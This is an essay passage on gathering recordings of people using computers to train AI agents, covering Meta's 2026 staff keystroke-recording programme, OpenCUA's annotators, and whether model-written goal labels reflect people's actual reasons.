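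Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated its strivings on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was 1.25, and 80% of the ratings were at least 1. People's descriptions of their lives improved individual strivings, which is further evidence that a recording leaves out part of a person's motivation. A week is too short to show whether the strivings were long-term aims.

### Recording people at work

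Companies have begun to collect recordings from their own staff. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots on their work computers, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said this was not possible on a work laptop.

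More than 1,500 workers signed a petition. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that by June staff could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that Meta decided later that month to pause the programme while it investigated security concerns. Token Runner found conflicting accounts of whether the recordings had trained any model.

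None of these accounts mentions Meta asking employees what they were trying to do. Meta gave mouse movements, clicking buttons and using drop-down menus as examples of what it wanted, and an agent could learn these skills without knowing much about anyone's goals. To learn which tasks to do and when to stop, the agent would need goal labels, which a model would probably have to write.

Goals could be difficult to label in a log of a normal working day. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) includes part of a real log in which someone switches repeatedly between a cricket match and charts of a model's training progress. The log records each action but not the reason for it. The person may have been watching cricket while waiting for the training to finish, or checking the charts to feel less guilty about watching cricket.

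OpenCUA's annotators, by contrast, supplied their goals. Wang and colleagues recruited them through crowd-work platforms and annotation companies, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, annotated the recordings made on the Ubuntu operating system. The annotators signed consent forms and could review and edit a recording before submitting it with a description of the task. Goals are easier to collect when people perform tasks for a dataset, as these annotators did, but the work is less realistic than that of Meta's employees, who were doing their real jobs.

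### Plausible reasons and real ones

A model that writes a label afterwards may produce a sensible reason that the person didn't have. The risk is clearest when the model is given the person's action first. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), a model receives a record of someone's online shopping and has to write a reason for every action. The prompt says that a shopper who closes the browser didn't find anything they wanted, but the shopper might have found the product and decided to wait until payday, or been interrupted by the doorbell. *Shop-R1* (2025) uses nearly the same prompt. OpenCUA's model is also given the action before it writes the reasoning, so it will always produce a reason for what the person did.

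Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people explain their own behaviour using general ideas about why people act. A language model has only such ideas and the recording, and lacks whatever access the person has to their own thoughts.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the written reasoning matches what the annotators thought. OpenCUA's agents completed more tasks after training on longer reasoning, but that reasoning only had to lead to good actions. The higher success rate therefore isn't evidence that the annotators had those reasons.

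Whether a label is correct matters when circumstances change. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone who books a flight, where either the price or the departure time could explain the choice. If the cheapest flight next month leaves at 5 a.m., an agent with the wrong label will book the wrong flight.

#### Asking closer to the time

Researchers have several ways to get the reason from the person without relying entirely on memory:

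| Work | When people give their reason or intention | How |
|---|---|---|
| *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) | Before a session | An assistant asks for it, with clarifying questions |
| *GUIDE* (2026) | During the task | They think aloud |
| *Act2Intention* (2026) | When they switch to another app | A box asks for a short description |
| *OPeRA* (2025) | Just after a click | A pop-up asks why they clicked |

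Each method has a drawback. A pop-up that asks why someone clicked "buy now" interrupts the task and may prompt them to invent a justification. Thinking aloud avoids that question, but according to *PointAloud* (2026), people get too little encouragement to keep talking and often don't know what the system is capturing. Collecting an intention before a session prevents it from being a rationalisation of what happened, but the intention can be out of date ten minutes later.

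In *GUIDE*, a model drafts the labels from the person's narration and the video, and human annotators refine them. The models under test see only the video and have to infer what the narration revealed. This is a better test of goal inference than one based on instructions, because the labels draw on the person's own words.

Few studies have asked people to check a model's account of their own aims. The main examples are by Shaikh and colleagues and Sapkota and colleagues, with 18 people in the email test, five in the screen test and 14 in Tempo's. These checks are fairly lenient, since people may accept a sensible and flattering explanation of their week even if they had not thought of it before. A stricter test would collect people's intentions in advance, hide them from the model, and then ask the same people to choose between the model's label and a plausible alternative. In the flight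 example, the traveller would choose between "the cheapest" and "the one that left after breakfast".
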